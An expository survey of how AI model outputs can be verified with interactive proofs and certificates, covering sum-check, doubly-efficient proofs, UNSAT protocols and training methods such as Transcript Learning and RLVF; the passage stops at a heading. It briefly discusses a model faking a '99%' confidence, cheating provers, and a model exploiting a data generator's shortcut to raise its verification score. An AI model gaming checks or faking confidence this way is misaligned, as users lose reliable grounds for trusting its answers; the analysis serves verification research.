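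Testing a model requires correct answers to compare with its own. Euclid's method provides them for greatest common divisors, but in many other fields they are hard to obtain. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, give the example of models that predict how proteins interact, where checking one prediction may mean making the proteins and imaging them.

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff addressed this with *PAC verification*, an interactive proof about the result of learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let D be a distribution of questions x with correct answers y, and let the error of a model h be L(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y]. An untrusted prover wants the verifier to accept a model from some class H. The verifier should accept only if

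L(h) ≤ (smallest error in H) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Completeness and soundness carry over, each with a small probability of error. The verifier must manage with fewer labelled examples than learning would take, or with a weaker kind of access to them. As *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) explains, the prover may be able to ask for the answer to any question it likes while the verifier sees only random examples.

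The guarantee compares h with the best model in H. If every network of the chosen size gets 30% of the pairs wrong, a network that gets 30% wrong passes.

A verifier working alone needs on the order of 1/η² labelled examples to measure a model's error to within η. Canetti and colleagues describe how the protocol of Goldwasser's group passes most of this work to the prover. The verifier asks the prover for the correct answers to about 1/η² questions, and hides among them about 1/η questions whose answers it already knows. With η = 1% and constants ignored, that is 10,000 questions, of which the verifier must label only 100. The prover can't tell which 100. If it lies about 1% of the answers, the verifier catches it about 63% of the time with 100 hidden questions and about 95% of the time with 300. Lies about fewer than 1% of the answers shift the measured error by less than the tolerance.

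Canetti and colleagues reduce the hundred protein experiments to one by assuming two competing provers, at least one of them honest. The verifier asks both for the answers. If they disagree, it checks one disputed answer itself and from then on accepts the answers of the prover that was right. This version identifies the better of two models, but the guarantee no longer holds if both provers lie together.

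All these protocols need the prover to be online, and it may have to repeat heavy computation for each new customer. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, replace the interaction with a certificate that the company publishes once. They consider algorithms that learn through *statistical queries*, each of which returns the average of some quantity over the distribution, to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, has this form, since each step estimates how the average error changes when the parameters move slightly. Because every query depends on the answers to earlier ones, an algorithm that keeps reusing the same examples begins to overfit them, so learning needs a lot of data.

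For a deterministic algorithm, the certificate is simply the list of answers to its k queries. The verifier feeds them back into the algorithm and so finds out all k queries before looking at its own data. It can then test every published answer on one batch of fresh examples. The sample counts, up to constants and, for the prover, logarithmic factors, are:

- prover: √k / τ²
- verifier: log(k) / τ²

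For a million queries and τ = 0.01, that is about 10 million examples for the prover and 140,000 for the verifier.

Each customer can run this check on their own examples. If the certificate passes, the model is valid for that customer's distribution, even if the company learned from different data. An honest certificate is guaranteed to pass only when the two distributions are the same. Ngo and Kim get the same counts for algorithms that use randomness in a fixed number of stages, but as an argument and with an idealised hash function.

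The customer saves data but very little computing time, because following the queries means running the learning algorithm again. Few customers could afford to do that for a large language model. They would also still have a guarantee only about average accuracy, so the network could answer 51 instead of 53 every time it is asked for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159.

### Proving that a model is always right

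The customer could stop checking answers if the network equalled the true function on every input. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, ask how many labelled examples are needed to show this from behaviour alone. A set of examples is enough if every network in the class considered that matches the true function on those examples also matches it on all other inputs.

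Their argument uses networks that are each wrong only on a small set of inputs. They consider yes/no functions of n input bits, such as one bit of the greatest common divisor. The 2^t possible settings of t chosen input bits divide the inputs into 2^t blocks. For each block, they construct a network that computes the function correctly outside the block and makes at least one mistake inside it. A test example lies in only one block, so it can expose only one of these networks, and ruling them all out takes at least 2^t examples.

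The faulty networks need surprisingly little extra machinery. In a threshold circuit, each gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. One more gate can recognise a block and override the output there, without adding depth if the circuit is already at least two gates deep. In an idealised transformer, one more attention head in the last layer and six more coordinates in the vector at each position do the same. Some functions need only polynomially many examples within the original class but exponentially many once the class allows the extra gate or head.

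With t = n, each block is a single input, so every input must be tested. For pairs of 32-bit numbers there are 2^64 inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show that the number of examples stays exponential even if the network may make polynomially many mistakes. An error rate of 1% is much easier to certify, but on these inputs it allows about 1.8 × 10^17 wrong answers.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary training may seldom produce a network with one hidden fault, but the experiments give some reason for concern. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions, with supervision of the intermediate steps. Some of them passed extensive checks without an error and then made mistakes on a large held-out test, often on different inputs for different models. The theorem does not rule out proving a network correct by analysing its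 weights.

A verifier for individual answers avoids the problem. It doesn't have to detect a hidden fault at 212 and 159 in advance, because it will reject the 51 if a customer ever asks about that pair.

### Confidence and explanations

The network might also report 99% confidence in the answer 51, but that figure is just another output of the same network. A provider could program the network to print "99%" after every answer, and the verifier would have no grounds for rejecting any of them. If 99% of the answers given with this confidence are right, the network is *calibrated*, which is useful to know but is again an average over questions.

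A written explanation can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose the network writes that 212 − 159 leaves 51 and that 159 is 3 × 51. This looks like Euclid's method, and a hurried reader could accept it, although both statements are false. A program that recomputes each line rejects it. The explanation becomes a certificate only when there is such a program and a proof that no wrong answer can pass it.

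An explanation also doesn't show how the network arrived at its answer. The network may have recalled 53 from its training data and written out Euclid's steps afterwards, and those steps would still prove that 53 is correct.

| Claim | What the user trusts | What the proof establishes | What the user may conclude about one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | the verifier and its definition of a correct answer | no prover can get a wrong answer accepted, except with probability at most s | it is correct, up to the soundness error |
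| This network produced the answer | the verifier, the published commitment and cryptographic assumptions | the committed weights give this output for this input | where it came from, but not whether it is correct |
| The model is accurate on average | the verifier, its sample of labelled examples and, in some protocols, one honest prover | the error on the sampled distribution is small, or close to the best in a class | it is probably correct if the question is a random draw from that distribution |
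| The model is right on every input | the labels, and that the model belongs to the class considered | every model in the class that fits the examples equals the target | it is correct |
| None: the model states a confidence or explains itself | the model | nothing, unless a sound verifier checks the explanation | nothing with a guarantee |

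## Which questions have checkable proofs, and what the proofs cost

A user can reject 51 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 because Bézout coefficients are short and easy to check. For other questions, the known proofs may be too long to read or take too much work to produce. Amit and colleagues leave aside which questions have usable proofs, but they list the four usual measures of the resources a proof requires: the verifier's running time, the honest prover's running time, the number of bits the two exchange, and the number of rounds.

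The natural baseline for the running times of both the verifier and the honest prover is T, the time it takes to find the answer without proving it. The verifier should need much less time than T. If the honest prover needs far more than T, a model that can find the answer may still be unable to prove it correct.

### Matrix products and other linear algebra

Some answers need no proof at all. Suppose a model multiplies two n × n matrices A and B and returns C. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, which is a billion for n = 1,000. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper test:

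1. Pick a random vector v by tossing a coin for each entry, 0 or 1.
2. Compute Bv, and multiply the result by A.
3. Compute Cv.
4. Reject if A(Bv) and Cv differ. Otherwise accept, or repeat with a new v.

One trial takes three matrix-vector products, about 3 million steps for n = 1,000.

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the model returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. The vector v = (0, 1) exposes the mistake, because A(Bv) is (22, 50) and Cv is (22, 51). The vector (1, 1) exposes it too, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) don't.

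A wrong C fails for at least half of the vectors. If C is wrong, AB − C has a non-zero entry in some column j. The vectors form pairs that differ only in entry j. Switching that entry changes A(Bv) − Cv by column j of AB − C, which isn't zero, so at most one vector in each pair can pass. A wrong C therefore passes each trial with probability at most 1/2. Twenty trials bring the probability of passing them all below one in a million and take only 60 million steps.

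The prover sends only its answer, so whenever a model multiplies matrices correctly, it also proves its answer correct. Its Verifiability equals its correctness to within the soundness error.

Other questions need a little help from the prover. An example is the claim that a matrix A over a finite field is invertible, which means that Aw = b has a solution w for every vector b. The verifier sends a random b, the prover solves for w, which takes most of the computation, and the verifier computes Aw and compares it with b. If A isn't invertible, at most 1/p of the vectors b have a solution, where p is the number of elements in the field.

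*Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra* (Dumas and Kaltofen, 2018) gives a two-part proof of a matrix's rank, the size of its largest invertible square block. A proof of invertibility shows that the rank is at least the claimed value, and a second proof shows that it is no larger. The verifier needs two matrix-vector products and roughly n further operations, so for a matrix with few non-zero entries, the check takes little longer than reading the matrix.

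Dumas and Kaltofen also give an example of how interaction can shorten a proof. Some certificates for matrices of whole numbers rely on a factorisation whose entries are very long. To keep the check fast, an earlier method stored the factorisation modulo many different primes, and the verifier tested the version for one prime picked at random. A wrong factorisation can pass for only a few primes. But the stored list takes about n³ bits, while the matrix and the answer take about n². In their version, the verifier picks the prime first and the prover computes the factorisation for that prime alone, which reduces the message to about n² bits. For several of their certificates, the prover's extra work is also a fraction of T that approaches zero as the matrices grow.

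### Counting with the sum-check protocol

All of these matrix questions have fast algorithms. Nobody has one for counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula, and yet the count has an interactive proof. It uses the sum-check protocol, which also appears in proofs of inference. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not b or c).

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "and" becomes multiplication, so the formula turns into the polynomial

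p(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab)(1 − b + bc).

The expression p equals 1 on every satisfying assignment and 0 on every other setting, so the number of satisfying assignments is the sum of p over the eight settings, which is 4. Since p is a polynomial, the verifier can also evaluate it at numbers that aren't truth values, such as 5. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, but the numbers here are small enough to write in the ordinary way.

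1. The prover claims 4. It adds up p over all settings of b and c, leaves a open, and sends the result, 2a + 1. At 0 and 1 this gives 1 and 3, which add up to 4. The verifier picks a = 5 at random, where the polynomial equals 11.
2. With a fixed at 5, the prover adds up over c and sends 4b² − 13b + 10. At 0 and 1 this gives 10 and 1, which add up to 11. The verifier picks b = 3, where the value is 7.
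3. With b fixed at 3, the prover sends 14 − 21c. At 0 and 1 this gives 14 and −7, which add up to 7. The verifier picks c = 2, where the value is −28.
4. The verifier computes p(5, 3, 2) from the formula. It is −7 × 4 = −28, so the verifier accepts.

A prover that claims 7 can't send 2a + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 wouldn't add up to 7. It might send a + 3 instead, which equals 2a + 1 only at a = 2. If the verifier picks 5, the prover then has to defend the value 8, although the true value is 11. This is a false claim about a shorter sum, and in the last step the verifier computes the true value itself. The prover must not know the random choices in advance. If it knew that the verifier would pick 2, it could claim 7, send a + 3, and answer truthfully from then on.

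If the polynomials have degree at most d, a false claim becomes true in any one round with probability at most d divided by the size of the field. Over n variables the soundness error is therefore at most

n × d / (field size).

Here n = 3 and d = 2, because b appears squared. With the prime 2^61 − 1, the error is below 3 × 10^-18. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) proves the general bound in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. As motivation, the paper lists several published proof systems with mistakes in their design or analysis, one of which affected the cryptocurrency Zcash.

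With 100 variables, the verifier only receives 100 short polynomials and evaluates p once. But to compute its first message, the honest prover must sum over all 2^99 settings of the other 99 variables. At a billion settings a second, the whole proof would take about 40 trillion years. Even if a formula is so easy that a good solver can show in a fraction of a second that it has no satisfying assignment, the prover in this protocol still has to go through the whole truth table.

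### Doubly-efficient proofs

A computation that can be carried out in practice has far fewer than 2^100 steps, and proving something about those steps need not take much longer than running them. In a *doubly-efficient proof*, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is faster still, but soundness must hold against every prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies such proofs to computations that consult an oracle and requires the verifier to run in near-linear time.

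Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum built the first general protocol of this kind in 2008. The protocol treats the computation as a circuit with layers of gates, where each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The prover starts with a claim about the output. A run of sum-check then replaces the claim about one layer with a claim about the next one down, which is possible because each value in a layer is a sum over the gates of the layer beneath it. Repeating this for every layer leaves a claim about only the input, which the verifier already has, without the verifier ever seeing the values in between.

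If the circuit has T gates and D layers, the verifier's time grows with D, a power of log T, and the length of the input. This saves the verifier a lot of time when the circuit is wide and shallow. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes about two billion gates but only 11 layers, one of multiplications and ten in which the products are added in pairs. If each step depends on the one before, as in an ordinary computer program, D is close to T and the verifier saves no time.

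Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum removed the dependence on depth in 2016, for computations that use a limited amount of memory. The prover sends snapshots of the computer's memory taken at regular intervals, which split one claim about a long run into many claims about short runs. Checking every short run would save no work, and a random sample would usually miss a single false claim, so the protocol adds tests that force a prover who lies about one run to be inconsistent about many. A small sample is then enough. The protocol repeats this step on ever shorter runs.

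After nearly ten years without progress, *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) extended the proofs to longer computations. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extended the range again with a simpler protocol. In the table, n is the input length, S is the memory the computation uses, and "polynomial" means at most some fixed power.

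| Protocol | Computations covered | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proof of IP = PSPACE | memory S | at least exponential in S log S | polynomial in S and n |
| Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum | circuits with T gates and D layers | polynomial in T | D × a power of log T, plus about n |
| Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum | polynomial memory, T up to n^((log n)^δ) for a small constant δ | polynomial in T | polynomial in n |
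| Berger and colleagues | polynomial memory, T up to about n^√(log n / log log n) | T × a polynomial in n | polynomial in n |
| Chen and colleagues | polynomial memory, T up to about n^(log n) | polynomial in T | polynomial in n |

The new limit comes from a general bound on the verifier's time, which is polynomial in S and 2^√(log T). When T = n^(log n), √(log T) equals log n, so 2^√(log T) is just n. For much longer computations, 2^√(log T) grows faster than any polynomial in n. With n = 1,000, the limit is already about 10^30 steps, more than any computer will carry out, so the extension matters mainly for theory. A user would care more about the exponents and constant factors, which "polynomial" does not specify.

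A user with many answers to check might also want a single proof that covers them all. For NP questions where each "yes" has exactly one valid certificate, this is possible with messages only slightly longer than one certificate. Other NP questions can have many valid certificates, as when a formula has many satisfying assignments, and Berger and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that not all of NP allows proofs this short.

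These protocols prove that a known algorithm gives a certain result. A model that reached the same result by recognising a pattern would still have to run the algorithm to produce the proof, which an ordinary program could do just as well.

### A model checker that proves its results

*iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) presents a working tool that certifies its own answers. The tool, iSMC, is a *model checker*, a program that decides whether the design of a system such as a circuit has a stated property, for example that it can always return to a safe state. The "model" here is a description of the system, not a machine-learning model.

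iSMC stores sets of states as *binary decision diagrams*, which are compressed flowcharts for yes/no functions, and reaches its answer through a long series of operations on them. It then gives the verifier the list of operations without the diagrams. The verifier treats each diagram as a polynomial and asks for values at random points, working back from the final result to the description of the system. The prover doesn't have to compute these polynomials separately, because a modified version of the algorithm that builds the diagrams produces them along the way.

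Czerner and colleagues took hardware designs from a 2025 competition and kept the 53 on which iSMC finished within 15 minutes. Solving and proving these together took on average twice as long as solving alone, and at most 2.8 times as long. The verifier took at most 3.6 seconds and was on average 33 times faster than the prover. The soundness error was below 2.6 in 10 million.

The larger slowdown is in finding the answer. iSMC's solver took 5.84 times as long on average as NuSMV, an established model checker that offers no proofs. Czerner and colleagues attribute this mainly to an operation that speeds up NuSMV but that they can't yet certify directly. Measuring overhead against iSMC's own solver therefore understates how much time a proof adds for the user. The verifier's time also depends on the number of operations in the list, and in the worst case that number grows exponentially with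 the size of the design.

Working back from the result means keeping every diagram in memory until the end. iSMC can avoid this by running the protocol in the opposite direction, with all the random points fixed at the start. A prover that stores those points can then cheat, like the sum-check prover who knows that the verifier will pick 2. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than soundness against every prover, because it holds only if the prover discards each question before the next one arrives. Czerner and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a program that may have bugs but isn't malicious, particularly if its code is public.

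### Being able to answer without being able to prove

Doubly-efficient proofs cover questions that have a reasonably fast algorithm. A trained model would be most valuable for questions where no such algorithm is known, but it may answer those correctly without being able to prove its answers.

Fast tests can show, for example, that a 300-digit number is composite without finding a factor. If the verifier accepts only a factor as proof, a prover that can only run such a test will fail, even though its answer is right. The designer can fix this by having the verifier run the test itself, which is easy, but other questions may have no such fix.

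Blum and Kannan's program checkers can question only the program under test, and that program only answers instances of its own problem, so whatever convinces the checker must consist of such answers. Blum and Kannan showed that a yes/no problem has a checker exactly when its "yes" and "no" answers both have interactive proofs of a restricted kind. In these proofs, the honest prover only answers further instances of the same problem, and a cheating prover can't adapt its replies to what the verifier asked earlier. For such problems, a program that can answer every instance correctly can also prove its answers. However, Dumas and Kaltofen point out that some of these checkers, including the one for matrix rank, can take longer than the original computation.

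Satisfiability meets half of this condition. Suppose a model can reliably tell whether a formula is satisfiable but can't produce a satisfying assignment. A user can still find one by setting the first variable to true and asking whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. If it is, the user keeps that value; otherwise, the user sets the variable to false. The user then does the same for each remaining variable. For 100 variables, 100 more yes/no answers determine a satisfying assignment, which serves as the certificate for the original "yes".

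Graph isomorphism meets the whole condition, since a prover that can tell whether two graphs match only has to compare the shuffled graph with each original. Counting satisfying assignments also meets it, because every value the sum-check prover sends is a kind of weighted count that it can compute by counting the satisfying assignments of other formulas. A prover that could count them for every formula could therefore prove its counts, though no fast way of counting is known.

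*Nearly Optimal Average-Case Complexity of Counting Bicliques Under SETH* (2020) gives a proof system with a fast honest prover for counting the bicliques in a graph. A biclique consists of two groups of points, with every point in one group joined to every point in the other. When the group sizes are fixed, a prover can prove the count if it can answer the same kind of counting question about other graphs. For a graph with n points, the verifier needs only a power of log n such answers. An earlier proof system for a related problem didn't guarantee that the ability to count was enough for its honest prover.

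For some questions in NP, being able to tell that a short certificate exists is not enough to find it or prove that it exists, at least under a plausible assumption. Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser showed this in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (1994). They called an interactive proof *competitive* if its honest prover runs in randomised polynomial time and can get answers to instances of the question it is proving. They then constructed questions in NP whose "yes" answers have no competitive proof, assuming that certificates give extra power even to algorithms that run for double-exponential time, roughly 2^(2^n) steps. These questions are not among the hardest in NP, for which the step-by-step search for an assignment always works.

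### Proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment

Nobody knows whether a prover that can only decide satisfiability can convince a verifier that a formula is unsatisfiable. In the known protocols, the prover shows that the number of satisfying assignments is zero, and counting them appears to be much harder than deciding whether one exists.

A polynomial-time prover without such help almost certainly can't do it. If it could, a user could run the prover and verifier together on any formula and tell from the verdict whether the formula is unsatisfiable. This would be a fast randomised algorithm for satisfiability, and hence for all of NP, and very few researchers believe such an algorithm exists.

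In *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) compare the prover's running time with that of a particular solver. They call a protocol competitive with a solver if, on every formula, the prover's running time exceeds the solver's by at most a polynomial factor. If the solver is fast on a formula, the prover should be reasonably fast too.

Many solvers rest on a rule called *resolution*. From the brackets (x or y) and (not x or z), it derives (y or z), because y must be true if x is false, and z must be true if x is true. Deriving an empty bracket, which no assignment can satisfy, proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. The list of derivations is a certificate, but it can be enormous. For formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons fit in n holes with no sharing, the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n, even though the task is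 obviously impossible. Certificates from current solvers can reach hundreds of gigabytes and, in extreme cases, hundreds of terabytes.

The 2024 protocol uses the Davis–Putnam procedure, a solving method from the 1960s that removes variables one at a time by resolution. Each intermediate formula has its own polynomial, and the verifier checks the steps between them at random points, so it never reads the derivation. The program solved 79 of 108 test formulas within 20 minutes. On those 79, the verifier took about a ten-thousandth as long in total as a conventional check of the certificates, and the prover was slower than the plain solver by a nearly constant factor. The protocol's weakness is that it relies on Davis–Putnam, which is several orders of magnitude slower than modern solvers.

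*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to any resolution proof. Its protocol, ResCertify, handled all but 16 of 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas within an hour each. For the larger formulas, which have up to 250 variables, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than a conventional program reading the certificate. The prover took about 150 times as long as the solver had needed to find the proof. Both the solver and the conventional program are older tools that use plain resolution. The authors extrapolate that the verifier could check a one-terabyte proof by exchanging about 50 kilobytes, though they acknowledge that this is speculative.

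This speed comes with a weaker guarantee. ResCertify needs two provers that can't communicate, or one prover and a second party that forgets each question before the next. The verifier can't confirm either condition. The implementation also skips one of the protocol's two tests. It still checks that the proof is correct, but assumes without checking that the data has the form of a resolution proof. Czerner and colleagues conclude that such protocols protect against faults but not against attackers. The method also doesn't extend to DRAT, the certificate format that almost all modern solvers use.

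When a model answers that a formula is unsatisfiable, it has three options, none of which works for every formula. It can send a conventional certificate if a short one exists, follow a protocol built around a slow solver, or require the user to trust something besides the verifier.

### When no short proof exists

Many everyday claims, like claims of unsatisfiability, deny that something exists. A model that plans a delivery round can prove that its route is 480 km long by listing the stops. But the claim that no shorter route exists has no known certificate that is guaranteed to be short. A designer can avoid the problem by changing the question, for example to ask for a route under 500 km.

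Some questions probably have no interactive proof with a single prover. The theorem IP = PSPACE implies that a question that needs more than polynomial memory has no such proof, however powerful the prover. Deciding who wins from a given position in chess, generalised to an n × n board, is as hard as any problem that can be solved in exponential time. If some of those problems need more than polynomial memory, as most researchers expect, then no single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every true claim that White wins. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that two provers that can't communicate could do it, but the verifier would again have to trust that they are isolated.

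For *undecidable* questions, which no algorithm answers correctly in every case, the obstacle doesn't depend on an unproven assumption. The standard example is whether a program ever stops. If the program stops, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, and the verifier can check it by running the program for that many steps. But no computable limit on that number holds for all programs that stop, so the check may take far longer than any polynomial in the program's length.

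A program that runs forever may have no proof that it does. Suppose a verifier accepted some certificate for every program that never stops, and none for any program that stops. Then one could decide whether any given program stops by running it while trying all possible certificates in order of length, until either the program stopped or the verifier accepted a certificate. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this question is undecidable. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial property of what a program computes is also undecidable, including whether it sorts every list correctly.

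These results rule out a verifier that is both sound and complete for all programs. Programmers can still prove that a particular sorting program is correct, and they regularly do. A verifier for such proofs can be perfectly sound but incomplete, because some correct programs have no proof that it accepts. It then doesn't meet the definition by Amit and colleagues, which requires completeness for every question. But the argument that a model with Verifiability b gives correct answers with probability at least b − s uses only soundness, so it still applies. The missing proofs lower the Verifiability that a model can reach by an amount that depends on which programs people ask about.

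## Training a model to prove its answers

Even when every correct answer has a short proof that an honest prover can find quickly, a model still has to learn to write that proof. Training normally adjusts a network by calculating how a small change in each parameter would change some score. The verifier V is an ordinary program that outputs only "accept" or "reject", so the trainer can't calculate how its verdict would change with the parameters. Amit and colleagues propose two methods that don't need this calculation. In *Transcript Learning*, the model imitates records of conversations that V accepted. In *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* (RLVF), the model makes its own attempts and the trainer reinforces those that V accepts.

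Both methods assume that the trainer has V's code and can run it as often as needed. Verdicts are therefore much cheaper than the human ratings that developers use to train chat models. But V gives only one verdict, at the end of the conversation, and no feedback before then.

### Imitating accepted transcripts

A *transcript* contains the answer y, V's queries and the model's replies. For greatest common divisors, V makes no queries, so a transcript for 212 and 159 is the answer 53 followed by the coefficients 1 and −1.

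A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability that it writes a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it has to supply. One step of Transcript Learning goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws a question x from μ and takes an accepted transcript for it.
2. For each token of the answer and the replies, the trainer reads off α, the probability that the model would have written that token after everything that came before. V's queries serve only as context.
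3. For each of these tokens, the trainer computes d, the gradient of log α. This is the direction in which a change of the parameters raises log α fastest.
4. The trainer moves the parameters by λ × (product of all the α) × (sum of all the d), where λ is a small step size.

After N steps, the method returns the average of the parameter settings it passed through.

Suppose a transcript has three tokens, with α equal to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The model would write this transcript with probability p = 0.36. The sum of the d is the gradient of log p, and p times the gradient of log p is the gradient of p. Step 4 therefore moves the parameters in the direction that raises p. Averaged over questions and transcripts, the steps follow the gradient of

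A(θ) = Pr[the model's answer and replies match the accepted transcript],

where θ stands for the parameters. Amit and colleagues call A the *agreement*. V accepts whenever the model reproduces an accepted transcript, so Verifiability is always at least A(θ). Transcript Learning climbs this lower bound instead of Verifiability itself.

Ordinary language-model training leaves out the product of the α and so raises the average of log p. This also raises a lower bound on A, because A is never smaller than e raised to the average of log p. The two rules differ most at the start of training. In Amit and colleagues' encoding, the transcript for 212 and 159 takes nine tokens from a vocabulary of a little over 210. A model that assigns every token equal probability would write those nine with probability of about 10^-21, and the product of the α shrinks the training step by the same factor.

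### Where the transcripts come from

The trainer needs accepted transcripts but not access to the prover that produced them, so someone else can collect them in advance. If the honest prover runs in polynomial time, as in a doubly-efficient proof, the trainer can generate the transcripts by running it on questions from μ. For greatest common divisors, the extended Euclidean algorithm can serve as this prover.

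When no fast honest prover exists, one may still be able to choose a solution first and build a problem around it. Amit and colleagues give an example from cryptography. Setting up a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a public line, requires a large prime p and the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard in general. It is much easier to choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1, and test whether the result is prime. The factors 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 give 30,031, which is 59 × 509 and so not prime. Leaving out 13 gives 2,311, which is prime. The prime then serves as the question, and the factors of p − 1 serve as the proof.

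The same trick produces satisfiable formulas. The generator picks an assignment and writes down only brackets that this assignment satisfies. But these formulas are not typical, and Amit and colleagues warn that a model may learn features of the generator's output and fail on other formulas. With three variables in each bracket, the assignment satisfies seven of the eight possible patterns of "not". If the generator picks evenly among those seven, each variable appears in the form that the assignment makes true four times out of seven on average. In a long formula, a model could guess most of the assignment by counting which form of each variable is more common. That shortcut would raise its Verifiability on generated formulas but help little on a formula from, say, a scheduling problem.

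### Matching one proof among many

The greatest common divisor of 46 and 39 is 1, and the extended Euclidean algorithm proves it by finding the coefficients −11 and 13, since −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. The coefficients 28 and −33 also prove it, since 28 × 46 − 33 × 39 = 1. Adding 39 to the first coefficient and subtracting 46 from the second always gives another valid pair, so V accepts infinitely many proofs of this answer.

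A model that always sends 28 and −33 would satisfy V every time, yet its agreement with transcripts from Euclid's method would be zero on this question. Transcript Learning would train it to send −11 and 13 instead, which is no better for the user. High agreement is sufficient for high Verifiability, but this example shows that it isn't necessary.

Another problem arises if the source of transcripts gives different proofs for the same question. Suppose half of the transcripts for 46 and 39 contain −11 and 13 and the other half contain 28 and −33. No model can then match the transcript more than half the time, even if V accepts everything it sends. The trainer can avoid this with a source that always gives the same proof for the same question, as Euclid's method does.

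### How many transcripts are enough

Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning succeeds under the following assumptions:

- The agreement A is a concave function of the parameters, so a method that keeps climbing can't get stuck on a lower peak.
- The gradient of the log-probability of any token has length at most L.
- Some parameter setting within distance B of the starting point has an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.

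Let C be the largest number of tokens that the prover sends. If the number of transcripts N satisfies

N ≥ 4·C²·B²·L² / ε²,

then the expected Verifiability of the resulting model is at least 1 − ε.

The proof uses the standard result that, on a concave function, N gradient steps of suitable size come, on average, within B × (length of the longest step direction) / √N of the best value in range. Each step direction is a sum of at most C gradients, each of length at most L, and the product of the α can only shorten it, so its length is at most C·L. The method therefore falls short of the best setting by at most B·C·L/√N, and the bound on N makes this at most ε/2.

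For illustration, if C = 10, B·L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 4 million transcripts. Halving the message length to 5 tokens reduces this to 1 million, while halving ε instead raises it to 16 million. Designers of proof systems have long tried to shorten the prover's messages to reduce communication, and shorter messages also reduce the training data needed here.

Amit and colleagues acknowledge that concavity doesn't hold for neural networks in general. Paradise puts "necessary" in quotation marks when he presents this assumption in his lecture. The third assumption is also stronger than the main text of the paper suggests. The informal theorem there requires only that a model with high Verifiability exists, but the formal proof needs high agreement, which a model that sends 28 and −33 doesn't have.

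In practice, the assumptions also rule out starting from an untrained model. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so A can reach almost 1 within distance B only if its slope at the start is at least about 1/B. But every step includes the factor p, which limits that slope to C·L times the starting agreement. C·B·L must therefore be at least about 1 divided by the starting agreement. For the untrained model, whose starting agreement is 10^-21, the bound would then exceed 10^42 transcripts. If the starting model already matches one transcript in ten, C·B·L only has to be about 9. The theorem can therefore be informative for improving a model that already proves some of its answers, but it doesn't explain how a network learns to prove answers from scratch.

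### Learning from the verdict

RLVF works without transcripts from an honest prover. In each step, the model answers a question from μ, the trainer runs V, and the model replies to V's queries. If V rejects, the trainer discards the attempt. If V accepts, the trainer moves the parameters by λ times the sum of the d over all tokens the model wrote. Rejected attempts don't need gradients, which helps because computing gradients takes more computation than generating text.

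This rule has no product of the α because the model generates the transcripts itself. A transcript that the model writes with probability p turns up in a fraction p of the attempts, which supplies the same factor automatically. Verifiability is the total probability of all the transcripts that V accepts, and adding up their gradients gives the lemma that Amit and colleagues prove:

gradient of Verifiability = average of [1 if V accepts, otherwise 0] × (sum of the d).

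RLVF therefore climbs Verifiability directly. It reinforces 28 and −33 whenever the model sends them, and −11 and 13 as well.

It also reinforces any wrong answer that gets past V, but a small soundness error keeps such cases rare.

The main weakness of RLVF is its cold start. If V never accepts, the parameters never change. If V accepts one attempt in 10,000, the trainer needs 10,000 attempts on average to get one useful sample, and a batch of 2,048 attempts has only about a 19% chance of containing any. Amit and colleagues recommend starting with Transcript Learning until the model's Verifiability is well above zero, then using RLVF to increase it.

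Interactive proofs make the cold start worse. In the protocol for graph non-isomorphism, a prover that guesses passes all 20 rounds about once in a million attempts, even when its claim is true. The extra rounds protect the user from a cheating prover, but they also remove almost all of the early training signal. Users would still run all 20 rounds, but the trainer could start with one, which a guessing prover passes half the time, and add more as the model improves.

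Amit and colleagues have not proved that RLVF converges. RLVF is a *policy gradient* method, which trains an agent to repeat rewarded behaviour more often, and proving that such methods converge is difficult even in simpler settings. Paradise lists sample bounds for RLVF among his current projects.

### The experiment with greatest common divisors

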